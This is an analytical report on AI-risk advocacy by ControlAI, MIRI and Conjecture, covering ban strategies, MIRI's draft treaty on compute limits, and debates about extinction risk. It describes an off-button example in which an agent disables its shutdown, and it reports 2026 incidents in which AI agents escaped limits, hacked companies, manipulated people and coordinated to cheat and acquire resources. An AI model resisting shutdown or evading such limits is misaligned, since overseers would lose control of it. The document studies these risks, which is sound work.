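ControlAI expects about 2 billion views in the United States, or seven or eight for each adult, though prices vary so much that the number could be anywhere from 700 million to 5.3 billion. By its own rule of thumb, however, people need to see each message at least seven to ten times to remember it, and ControlAI has several messages. It therefore considers showing the advertisements about 30 times each to a tenth of adults, or 60 times to a twentieth. This would make a minority well informed, but ControlAI's theory requires awareness throughout society.

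The advertisements would also recruit people to write to their representatives. ControlAI had 180,000 email subscribers in April, and about 2% act on a typical appeal. If the list grew to 2 million, as the authors hope, and the rate stayed the same, one appeal would produce about 40,000 messages. Election campaigns might notice if those messages were concentrated in swing states.

### A 10% chance of a ban

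The authors put the chance of an international ban at about 10% with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million. They say in a footnote that the probabilities come "mostly by gut feeling", but list six barriers that they considered:

1. ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing extremely fast.
2. Its lower estimates hold, such as how many views a dollar of advertising buys.
3. The approach works at the new scale, and donors keep paying if a treaty takes more than a year.
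4. Superintelligence becomes one of the ten most prominent issues in the United States and two or three other major countries.
5. The governments that lead the effort understand the danger well enough to demand an effective ban.
6. The major powers, including the United States and China, decide that joining serves their interests. Otherwise, the coalition has to be strong enough to deter outsiders from building superintelligence.

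A ban requires passing all six barriers, so the probabilities multiply. For a total of 10%, ControlAI would need an average chance of about 68% at each barrier, given that it had passed the earlier ones. A total of 30% would require about 82%, and an average of 50% would give a total of 1.6%. The first three barriers are mostly about running a campaign, but the last depends on rival governments. If the chance of passing the last barrier were 5%, the total could not exceed 5%, even if the other five were certain.

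Two of the authors had made separate guesses, and both were close to these figures. One explained that he had first assigned a probability to each barrier. He then worried that anyone can make the combined probability as small as they like by adding barriers, so he went with his intuitive estimate, which the exercise had lowered slightly.

The plan was originally titled "$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI". One reader called the title clickbait and complained that the article gave no reason for a figure of 30% rather than 3% or 0.003%. He asked for a forecasting record, such as annual reports showing that ControlAI usually predicted its costs and results accurately. Others replied that forecasting skill is weak evidence of the ability to run a non-profit, and that people on the forum often use rough probabilities to show how confident they are. The authors changed the title, and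 the critic withdrew his downvote.

The estimates also imply diminishing returns. The first $50 million a year adds ten percentage points, at $5 million each, and the next $450 million adds another twenty, at $22.5 million each. The authors still regard this as cheap because they expect less opposition than an ordinary political campaign meets. They think opponents will find it hard to set groups against each other, since nearly everyone would lose if AI killed humanity.

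This probably underestimates the opposition. An AI company can argue that the risk is small or that China will go ahead anyway, without having to defend extinction. Miotti noted that lobbyists in Washington received nearly $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, and that a fund opposed to AI regulation had raised more than $125 million for elections. He said his estimate already allowed for such spending, which he expected to grow whether or not ControlAI did.

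### A treaty led by middle powers

ControlAI's paper *How middle powers may prevent the development of ASI* considers what countries weaker than the United States and China could do. The April plan follows a similar strategy. A few strongly motivated countries would start negotiations and offer others benefits for joining. They would pressure countries that refused, and if that failed, the coalition would have to be powerful enough to deter those countries from building superintelligence.

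The plan prioritizes the G7 because it includes the most powerful countries that ControlAI is confident it can influence democratically. For about $5 million more a year, ControlAI could keep one or two advocates in many other countries, including almost all of the G20. It wants to try many governments because nobody knows in advance which ones will respond.

One reader thought the United States should get at least 90% of ControlAI's growth, because a ban without American leadership was nearly impossible. The reader doubted that American voters pay attention to other countries except in wartime, and said that most people on Capitol Hill derided the European Union's AI Act. One of the authors replied that two or three determined middle powers could still start the effort, build popular support and let the United States take over the negotiations later. The reader accepted this only as a "Plan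 C".

Middle powers have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the Netherlands stopped exporting and servicing these machines, chip production would suffer, but companies could keep using the chips they already had. So the coalition could more easily slow a reluctant superpower than stop it.

The authors also argue, citing an annex of the paper, that countries share an interest in a ban as long as building superintelligence carries a significant risk of extinction. But governments may disagree about how large the risk is. A president who puts it at 2%, and is certain that a rival will build superintelligence if his country does not, may see racing as safer. He would share the interest in a ban only if he believed that the risk was much higher or that the rival would also stop.

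### The danger of starting a race

A more basic objection, which stems from the same problem, is that ControlAI's warnings could make governments build superintelligence sooner. The reader who raised it pointed to Elon Musk, whose worries about AI led him to help start OpenAI, and to Anthropic, whose founders were also worried. The reader argued that because politicians compete for power, convincing them that AI could become a superweapon would start a military race. The reader wanted a mass movement strong enough to overrule the people at the top.

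One of the plan's authors answered that Musk's case is weak evidence about governments. Altman was already an entrepreneur and Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, was already an AI researcher, so both had mostly carried on with the work they knew. Decisions in a democracy involve many more people, which should favour caution if those people understand the risk. A politician would also gain no lasting power from a superintelligence that nobody can control.

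Another reader noted that politics had worked reasonably well for limiting nuclear weapons. Somebody replied that politics had also worked very well for creating them, and that it is risky to call a plan "worth a shot" when it could make things much worse. A defender of the plan was so sure that everyone would die without a ban that he considered such calculations irrelevant. He accepted the danger because he had seen no other plan for achieving a ban. His argument will not persuade someone who thinks humanity has a fair chance of surviving without a ban.

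In a speech to the United Nations in September 2026, Donald Trump said "Whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to keep America ahead of China. Roll Call reported that he also repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Both sides could cite the speech. As the critic feared, a president had heard of superintelligence and wanted to win it. But Trump could have reached that view without ControlAI, and if leaders already see a race, warning them about extinction is less likely to start one.

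### The dispute over ControlAI's honesty

A critic accused ControlAI's leadership of being "quite consistently deceptive" and of "strategic conflation" of extinction risk. Miotti rejected this and asked for specific examples with sources. He complained that Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had made vague accusations against ControlAI for years.

In his defence, Miotti listed public statements about extinction risk by people at ControlAI and Conjecture. Leahy spoke about it in the House of Lords in September 2023 and at the Cambridge Union, a student debating society, a month later. The list also included *The Compendium* and *A Narrow Path*, both from October 2024, as well as the Canadian testimony and appearances on the BBC and Al Jazeera in 2026. Miotti added that extinction risk was on ControlAI's homepage and that more than 130 lawmakers supported campaigns that explicitly mentioned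 it.

This is a good answer to the claim that ControlAI hides its main concern, but a less complete answer to the charge of conflation. Miotti's list, which he presented as only a few examples, has no entry between October 2023 and October 2024, and ControlAI ran its deepfake campaign during that year. The campaign's policy paper did not mention extinction, so a supporter who read only that paper would not have learned which danger worried ControlAI most.

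In the April plan, Miotti and colleagues say that the deepfake campaign was sincere and that they think deepfakes need legislation. Someone can campaign honestly on one problem while worrying more about another, so the campaign alone does not prove an intention to deceive. Miotti and colleagues add that ControlAI now considers it a failure if its staff spend time promoting concerns about job losses or autonomous weapons.

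## MIRI's turn from research to advocacy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, had worked on alignment for about twenty years when it put policy and public communication ahead of research in 2023. Conjecture closed almost three years later. MIRI's chief executive is Malo Bourgon, who testified in Canada alongside people from ControlAI.

In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI says that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky then looked into the question, decided he had been completely wrong, and shifted the institute's focus to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mostly built a community of people interested in reasoning well and in risks to humanity's survival. In 2013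 it turned to agent foundations, the mathematical research it is best known for.

### An agent that accepts an off button

Agent foundations studies how an ideal agent would reason, regardless of its hardware or training method. An agent here is any system that chooses actions by how highly it ranks their results. One of the field's problems is how to design an agent that lets people correct it. Soares, Yudkowsky and two co-authors described this in their 2015 paper "Corrigibility".

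Suppose a robot scores 10 points for finishing a warehouse and 0 if its operators switch it off first. There is a 30% chance that they will press the off button, and disabling the button costs the robot 1 point of effort. Its expected scores are:

Leave the button alone: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Disable the button: 10 − 1 = 9

The robot disables the button, although nobody programmed it to want to survive. Its designers could give it 12 points for being switched off, but then it would score more by scaring the operators into pressing the button. If they give it exactly 10, the robot scores 10 whether or not anyone presses the button, so it has no reason to interfere.

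This scheme fails if the button's cable breaks. Repairing the cable would lose the robot 1 point and a working button would gain it none, so the robot leaves the cable broken. It would also leave the button out of any new robot it designed. The 2015 paper analysed a more general version of this scheme, found the same kind of fault and left the problem open.

Later work dealt with agents much smaller than the world they live in. A standard Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of complete descriptions of the world and shifts probability between them as evidence comes in. This can fail badly if the true description is missing from the list, and no real agent could list them all. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of infra-Bayesianism allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world, and the agent plans for the worst case in the rest. For example, an agent might know that a coin's odd-numbered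 tosses are fair but know nothing about the even-numbered ones. It would accept a slightly favourable bet on the third toss and refuse the same bet on the fourth.

A MIRI employee who commented on the 2025 fundraiser called the agent foundations work a "slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas became basic to later discussions of agency. The ideas clarified why correcting an AI is hard, but developers could not use them to make a language model safe.

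### The research programme that failed

In 2017 MIRI began a second, more engineering-heavy programme and kept most of it private. Nate Soares, then the executive director, hoped to find a practical way of building AI without gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. MIRI wanted systems built so that their thinking would be transparent, an aim Conjecture later pursued with cognitive emulation.

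Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the theory was flawed. Part of the problem was speed, because he thought alignment researchers had to finish before AGI arrived, and even a sound approach could be useless if it moved too slowly.

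Some staff left because the new direction did not suit their skills. Others tried to rescue the old programme or began different experiments. Money was not the immediate problem. MIRI expected to spend slightly over $7.4 million in 2020, more than it had planned, largely because it had moved staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. It forecast spending of between $6 million and $7.5 million for 2021. It had received $4.38 million in 2020 from the funder Open Philanthropy alone, and it held no winter fundraiser because it had no settled plan to present to donors.

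The update listed three possible futures for MIRI, all involving research: housing a variety of approaches, committing to a new one, or using ideas from the failed programme in later work. MIRI's leaders were already pessimistic about nearly every other alignment proposal they had seen, yet they did not suggest asking governments to stop AI development. The programme's failure left them without a plan, and they did not turn to politics for another two years.

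The employee who praised agent foundations thought the big research push had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. MIRI published so little of the research that outsiders cannot tell whether the idea was bad or just poorly executed.

### "Death with Dignity" and the TIME article

By late 2021 Yudkowsky was writing that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. On 1 April 2022 he announced in a LessWrong post that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He argued that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard, and that people should therefore try to improve its tiny chance of survival and call that dignity. Readers could take the post as an April Fools' joke, but its reasoning matched what he had been writing for months.

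Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. Doubling the odds adds one bit of dignity, whether the chance of survival rises from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 50% to 67%. On this scale, a researcher who expects to fail can still do something worthwhile. He also warned against planning as if some unlikely piece of good luck had already happened. Someone who makes three such assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is preparing for a world with a 0.8% chance of existing.

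The post changed the mood at MIRI more than the work. In 2021 and 2022 the institute looked for better plans, wrote up its views, supported its remaining research on a small scale and helped set up a shared office for other safety groups. Its agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it. According to the Longterm Wiki, MIRI's yearly spending from 2019 to 2023 ranged from $5.4 million in 2022 to $7.7 million in 2020.

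In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that he had not signed the Future of Life Institute's letter for a six-month pause because it understated the danger and asked for too little. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He also wrote that countries should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, which drew much of the criticism of the article.

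The article got a better reception than MIRI had expected. It was TIME's most visited page for a week, and MIRI's staff found that people with no technical background often reacted sensibly when they first heard about the risk. Later that year Bourgon attended a forum in the US Senate, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking those present for their probability of doom. These reactions gave MIRI a reason it had lacked in 2020 to think politics might work.

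### The strategy of 2024

MIRI made the change official in its January 2024 update, which set three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, public communication in support of it, and research, which would probably get lower priority than the other two. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical capacity to impose a halt later.

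MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that the institute had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and, "relatively speaking", more hopeful about agreements between governments. MIRI chose policy work without expecting it to succeed. Bourgon had written in January that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan looked worse.

Expected timelines to AGI also influenced MIRI's turn to advocacy. Most of its researchers took part in a poll in autumn 2023, and their median estimate was nine years until AGI. The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one person's estimate of 52.

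Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed in a footnote to the update. She thought research was the institute's real advantage in the medium and long term, and she did not expect much regulation within one to three years. She wanted technical work on safety standards, aimed at government scientists and decision-makers in the laboratories, instead of philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

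Another objection was that MIRI was giving up on a problem hardly anyone had tried to solve. The reader who raised it estimated that 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, and then Einstein changed the field within a year. The comparison shows that slow progress by a small group is poor evidence that a problem is unsolvable, but it gives less reason to think anyone will solve alignment within nine years, which is what MIRI doubted.

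Someone else worried that people might stop listening to MIRI about anything if it told the public that alignment was extremely hard and the laboratories then seemed to make progress. Another person, evidently a MIRI employee, replied that the institute should lose credibility if it turned out to be wrong, and added that they personally would be much less keen on government intervention if alignment looked solvable in time. MIRI's demand for a halt therefore depends on its pessimism about solving the technical problem.

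In May, Duleba (2024) put the objective more bluntly in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, saying that MIRI aimed to convince the major powers to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". MIRI did not want the shutdown to be permanent, and its January update said that never building superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy for humanity. Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should first try to become more intelligent, perhaps by running copies of human brains on computers, and leave alignment to those smarter successors.

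MIRI's staff changed along with its strategy. Bourgon had moved from chief operating officer to chief executive, and Soares had become president. The agent foundations team left in 2024, ending MIRI's longest-running line of technical work. A member of the new communications team, replying to a post by Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". MIRI also had a new Technical Governance Team, which studies how governments could control AI. The team's first products included MIRI's responses to a US consultation on AI models that anyone can download and to a United Nations report on governing AI. This work was closer to what Thiergart had asked for than a pure publicity campaign would have been.

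MIRI could do only limited lobbying because it is a 501(c)(3) charity, whereas ControlAI's American arm has a legal form that allows much more. In December 2024 MIRI had just over two years of reserves and dropped its plan to hold its first formal fundraiser since 2019. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) told supporters that without an international effort by governments to suspend frontier research, "an extinction-level catastrophe is extremely likely".

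### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares took this message to a general audience in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's main thesis, as quoted in LessWrong's *IABIED*, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky and Soares add that they do not mean this as hyperbole.

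Their argument explains why a powerful AI would become indifferent to people, the step that readers had found missing from *The Compendium*. Training selects for behaviour, and many different inner goals can produce the same behaviour while a system is weak. Evolution, for example, shaped people to seek out sugar because it provided energy, but people used their intelligence to invent sweeteners that contain almost none. Nobody watching early humans eat fruit could easily have predicted this. Similarly, a chatbot that learns to please its users may have a goal that only resembles pleasing them. With enough power, it could achieve that goal more easily through some artificial source, and would then no longer need the users.

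Engineers normally make a technology safe by studying its failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they could not try again after a superintelligence failed in this way. Developers can practise on weaker systems, though Yudkowsky and Soares expect some of the lessons to no longer apply once an AI becomes able to take over.

Lawfare's review found the book persuasive in style but its central thesis unproven. It identified three questions the book had not settled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. A reader who gives each point an 80% chance of going the way the authors expect, given that the earlier ones did, would put the chance of extinction at about 51%. That is far from the certainty of "everyone dies", but still a very high risk.

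The third question lies partly outside the book's thesis, which applies only if techniques and understanding stay roughly as they are. If researchers learned to read a model's goals reliably before anyone built a superintelligence, the prediction would no longer apply. The book's main claim here is that researchers will not learn to do this in time, which the evolution example cannot establish.

In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier objected instead that roughly the first two thirds of the book repeat a story that Yudkowsky and others had told mostly between 2005 and 2008, in which an AI suddenly improves itself beyond human reach and its values become distorted in the process. Much had happened since then, including the growth of a large field of AI safety. The argument's age doesn't make it wrong, but like the case in *The Compendium*, it depends heavily on a fast transition.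 If the rise is gradual, the dispute is over whether lessons from one system still hold for the next, and years of experience with language models should be relevant to that question.

Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate human jobs, also attacked the book. *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* is an annotated copy of its reply, in which the company acknowledges that critics accuse it of helping to destroy the world, so it has an obvious interest in the outcome. Mechanize treats the book as the nearest thing to a standard case for doom and argues, as the title suggests, that no evidence could refute that case. This is fair about the final prediction, since nobody would be left to record it, but less fair about the steps in the argument. If developers could train agents that never pursued unintended goals, even when nobody was watching, the book's claim about training would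 look much weaker.

### A treaty to stop the largest training runs

Two months after the book, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction, a figure many experts accept, would justify a halt lasting decades if necessary. A government could therefore have reason to sign without sharing the book's near-certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone.

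The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its executive council. A pause by either country alone would not be enough. The authors estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

The limits depend on the total number of operations used to train a model:

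| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The ban would start at a tenth of the training computation at which ControlAI's scheme requires only a licence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Nobody could train another model on that scale, but people could keep using the existing ones.

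To enforce this, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, all 16 would take

10²² ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 million seconds,

or 18 days, to reach the monitored level, and about five years to reach the prohibited one. A small laboratory could break the first rule unnoticed but would need a lot of patience to break the second. Ten such laboratories that secretly linked their machines could do it in six months.

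Finding chips that companies have already bought would be the hard part. To find them, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers, inspections and intelligence gathering. They reject a voluntary register because China and America would each assume that the other was hiding chips. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to data centres to check whether chips were running old models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking.

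The most unusual part of the treaty restricts research. According to the estimate the authors use, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take

10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²¹

after five years. That is below the level at which anyone would check, and 16 chips could do it in about a week. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer design alone saved a factor of about seven, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. So a limit on computation without a limit on research would have to keep falling until it covered home computers, which the authors think governments should not monitor even if they could.

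They believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. For training runs between the two limits, inspectors would check that developers used only methods from an approved list, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had continued the forbidden work. Research on self-driving cars and other specialised systems could continue, but it would be difficult to separate from the restricted research, because a technique that makes a driving model learn faster may also work on a language model.

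The coalition would first use export controls, diplomacy and sanctions against a country that refused to join or cheated, and could then escalate to other ways of disrupting the country's AI project. The draft is more diplomatic than Yudkowsky's article in TIME, but it also leaves open the use of military force.

Scher and colleagues discuss several objections to their plan, including that a system for tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. They propose multilateral controls and narrow powers to reduce this danger, and argue that a superintelligence controlled by one to ten people would be a worse threat to freedom. That argument will satisfy only readers who expect superintelligence to be possible fairly soon, because others would see a certain loss of liberty for an uncertain benefit.

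Another proposal is to pause briefly and let AI systems solve alignment. The authors think early systems may be too weak for this, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. They also concede that, because their plan leaves existing chips in place, a country that withdrew from the treaty could start a large training run quickly. It might need a decade or more if the coalition had dismantled the chips and the factories. They kept the chips because they wanted a plan that governments might accept and that preserved today's useful AI.

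They say that the political will does not exist yet, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, as arms control often has. The restrictions could end once alignment researchers had several years of success and broadly agreed on what works.

### The book's first year

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) marked the anniversary of the book's publication on 16 September. The book had been an instant bestseller. Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had praised it, and in January Representative Brad Sherman had held up a copy in Congress. These are signs of attention, but holding up the book does not show that Sherman supports the treaty it proposes.

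The three spent much of their review on the accidents that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had cited in support of their bill. AI agents began to break out of their limits inside OpenAI in May, two months before they hacked other companies. In a similar incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people. OpenAI did not give even a partial account until the end of July, and in August the public learned that the events were much worse than the first announcements had implied. The review describes groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

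These events support the book's claim that training can produce systems with aims their makers did not choose. They do not settle whether such a system could defeat humanity, because people could still shut these agents down. The summer was partly good news for critics who had hoped that weaker systems would give warning first, because they did, and some lawmakers responded.

Yudkowsky and his co-authors gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book and wrote that they needed "all hands on deck". A day earlier, Soares's *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026) had called for immediate action on the warning signs. The news site Zeteo paired the essay with one by the sceptical technology critic Paris Marx.

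MIRI's treaty became harder to apply as written that same year. MIRI had warned that if a model able to cause catastrophic harm already existed, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which would require more invasive inspections. In March 2026, according to Yudkowsky and colleagues, Anthropic found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. Limiting new training would not make that model less capable, so negotiators would now have to decide who may run it.

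## What the two turns show about beliefs and incentives

Conjecture and MIRI differed in age, legal form and research methods, but their leaders ended up asking governments for much the same thing.

| | Conjecture | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the turn | Gradual: its leaders backed a ban in June 2023, and the company began winding down in March 2026 | Changed its priorities in 2023 and published the new strategy in January 2024 |
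| Funding | About $10 million in 2022, mostly from venture investors | Donations and grants, with just over two years of reserves in December 2024 |
| Research outcome | An influential early report on sparse autoencoders, but no full public system for cognitive emulation | Mathematical work that clarified the problem, and an engineering programme that had "largely failed" by 2020 |
| Stated reason | Leahy: nobody can safely pursue a controllable superintelligence without a global ban | Researchers will probably not solve alignment in time, and governments might agree to a halt |
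| Later activity | Leahy leads ControlAI's American campaign | A draft treaty and a bestselling book |

Four explanations could account for the turns, and each predicts something different. If the leaders turned to campaigning because they lost faith that research could finish in time, their confidence should have fallen before they began to campaign. If they turned because money ran short or products failed, financial trouble should have come first. If the cause was a political opening in 2023, both organisations should have turned at about the same time, whatever the state of their research and finances. And if the founders were campaigners by temperament, they should have worked on persuading people from the beginning, while their research still looked promising.

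### What Leahy believed in 2022

In a long interview in July 2022, three months after Conjecture's launch, Leahy discussed Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity". He said of the danger from AI: "I expect to die. I expect this not to work out." He meant to try hard anyway and to enjoy the work. He liked the idea of dignity because it gives people credit for partial progress. He thought people who count only complete success may seize on a desperate plan, such as blowing up TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of advanced chips. In his view, anyone who proposed that had let despair replace clear thinking.

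He said Conjecture was unusual in acting on the possibility of AGI within five years, and that even a 30% chance justified this. He mostly agreed with Yudkowsky that researchers would not solve alignment in time.

Leahy started a research company despite this because he wanted many different attempts. "If you need to roll high, roll many dice," he said. If fifty research teams each have an independent 2% chance of solving alignment, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. But if all fifty rely on the same mistaken assumption, they may do no better than one. Leahy therefore valued approaches that differed from those of other organisations.

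He also expected the first solutions to limit what a system could do in exchange for making it easier to predict. For example, researchers might find a property that they could enforce in a neural network and that would rule out deception. Seven months later, Conjecture announced cognitive emulation, which also relied on limits, so the change of research programme was less abrupt than it looked from outside.

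### The debate with Rohin Shah

In December 2022 Leahy debated the risk with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. The moderator asked how likely AI was to get out of control and cause extinction or a similar loss of human power. Leahy said 90%, while Shah thought it less likely than not.

They agreed on more than these answers suggest. Both expected AI to become able to improve itself, and both thought a system's goals could fail to carry over to new situations. Leahy imagined an AI that seems helpful while it is weak but has learned only a crude version of what people want. Once it is clever enough, it puts everyone on a kind of super-heroin. He expected such a change to come quickly, since people went from farming to space travel in about 10,000 years and an AI would not have a skull to limit the size of its brain.

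Shah thought an AI would have to pursue goals far more consistently than existing models before it could take over, and that developers would have at least a year between the two stages. By then they could have better oversight tools and teams trained to find and correct bad behaviour. Leahy answered that this assumed the solution. Only a few hundred people were working on these problems, progress was slow, and nobody could yet reliably find all the faults in the much simpler models of the day.

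They also judged progress differently, so they could disagree about whether the same experiment showed that alignment research was succeeding. Leahy wanted methods that worked in every situation, whereas Shah asked whether developers could correct a model that did something bad although it knew enough to do better. By Shah's standard, further training that stopped a model from confusing lilac with violet would count as some progress. Leahy doubted that the fix would hold in all cases.

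Leahy's co-founder, Alfour, was pessimistic for similar reasons. In *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, a conversation from the same month, he cited a race between developers as well as the difficulty of alignment.

### The staff survey of 2023

Conjecture (2023) surveyed its employees in April 2023, two months after it announced cognitive emulation and two months before its leaders publicly backed a ban. Of the 23 people who responded, 22 answered each of two questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Respondents estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and the chance that AI would cause it in any way, including deliberate misuse.

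The median answer was 70% for loss of control and 80% for all causes. The means were lower, at 59% and 71%, because some people gave much smaller numbers, though none below 10%.

Eighteen people also estimated when AGI would arrive, and most chose 2030 or 2035. They could see that users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected it in 2031, which probably influenced them. They were much less certain how long it might take. When asked for the year by which AGI was 75% likely, they gave answers from 2029 to 2300.

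The extinction questions set no deadline, so one person may have been thinking of this century and another of the next thousand years. The answers also took into account the safety work that Conjecture and others would do. People who choose to work for a company whose chief executive puts the risk at 90% are not a random sample. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in the field, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

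Conjecture surveyed its staff only once, so the results cannot show whether their views were changing. The survey does show that people could put the risk far above 50% and still work at a research company, so a high estimate of the danger is not enough to explain why someone becomes a campaigner.

### Whether the odds changed

Leahy's trust in research clearly fell, but his dated statements give no sign that his estimate of the danger rose before he turned to politics. That estimate was already so high in 2022 that it had little room to rise.

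An example with invented numbers shows how this could change a person's plans. In 2022 someone might give research an 8% chance of saving humanity and a government halt 2%. A year later, after disappointing experiments and encouraging meetings with politicians, they might reverse the two figures. They would still put humanity's total chance of survival at about 10%, but they would have good reason to stop doing research and start writing to lawmakers.

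In the July 2022 interview, Leahy called the idea that neural networks are uninterpretable black boxes "completely wrong". He had found a lot of structure in them and thought it possible, though not likely, that a discovery fairly close at hand would clear up much of the confusion. That November, Conjecture's founders judged that most of their work had not made meaningful progress. By March 2023, Leahy was arguing that research of this kind would probably be dangerous on balance. He could still have believed that networks had structure, but he no longer expected that finding it would make AGI safe under the conditions in which companies were working.

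In undated LessWrong comments from his time at Conjecture, Leahy called regulation the most likely way to gain significant time. He favoured a limit on training computation, which he expected to slow AI without stopping it, since software would keep improving. For example, if developers used four times as much computation each year and better software made it three times as effective, their effective computation would grow 1,728-fold in three years, compared with 27-fold if the amount of computation were fixed.

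When someone asked Leahy what would happen if researchers solved AI deception, he replied that a real solution would be great and would lower his estimate of the odds of catastrophe, but not by much, because people could then misuse the systems they controlled. Success in research was therefore worth less to him than to someone who thought alignment was nearly the whole problem.

### Why Leahy wants a ban before the research

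Leahy explained his later view in *You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned*. The essay apparently appeared soon after he joined ControlAI, since a reader wished him luck in his new job. He assumes for the sake of argument that a research group has a plan that would produce a superintelligence it could control. To carry out the plan, the group must learn a great deal about intelligence and how to build it. Leahy thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence is much easier to build and lies on the same technical path, so the group will know how to build the dangerous version first. The group might then build it by accident, or someone might build it elsewhere after leaving with the knowledge or reading the group's papers.

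Conjecture's secrecy policy, which Leahy compared in 2022 to wearing a seatbelt, was meant to address the same problem. In the later essay, he wrote that a global ban with powerful enforcement had to be in place before anyone even considered working on safe superintelligence. By then he had given up hope that a careful company could do the research while others raced.

An employee of a leading AI company objected that the world could survive an unsafe superintelligence if safe ones had the vast majority of the computing power and used some of it for defence. Other readers replied that the unsafe system might be the company's own best model, running on company computers before any safe one existed. A system with little computing power could also do great harm, for instance by helping someone release smallpox. The employee's argument works only if safe systems come first, or soon enough to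 catch up, and if defending is not much harder than attacking.

Another reader denied that an unsafe superintelligence would be easier to build, because a developer has to make a system follow instructions before it can be used for anything. GPT-3.5 was much more useful than GPT-3 largely because training on human ratings made it better at doing what users wanted. This is a good reason to expect companies to correct faults that make their products worse, but OpenAI had the same incentive to control the agents that escaped in 2026 and failed to do so.

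One supporter of a ban saw it as time to write a textbook on safe superintelligence. The ban would last until building a safe superintelligence from the textbook was about as easy as building an unsafe one. Someone replied that nobody can know how large the gap in difficulty is. If so, that is a reason to begin a ban, but it also makes it hard to know when to end one. *A Narrow Path* expresses the hope that a new science of intelligence would solve this problem during the 20-year ban it proposes.

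### Money, politics and temperament

Financial trouble explains the closure of Conjecture better than its leaders' support for a ban. According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a third-party summary of his career, Leahy said in 2026 that the company had ended after a pivot to products. Conjecture had already been short of money in July 2022, when Leahy had projects, good applicants and enough managers but could not afford to hire more people. Still, the company was operating when its leaders turned to politics. Eight months after they called for a ban, Leahy said it had 20 people and listed advising politicians among its achievements.

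This explanation fits MIRI even less well. MIRI had no investors or products, and it was not short of money when its main programme failed.

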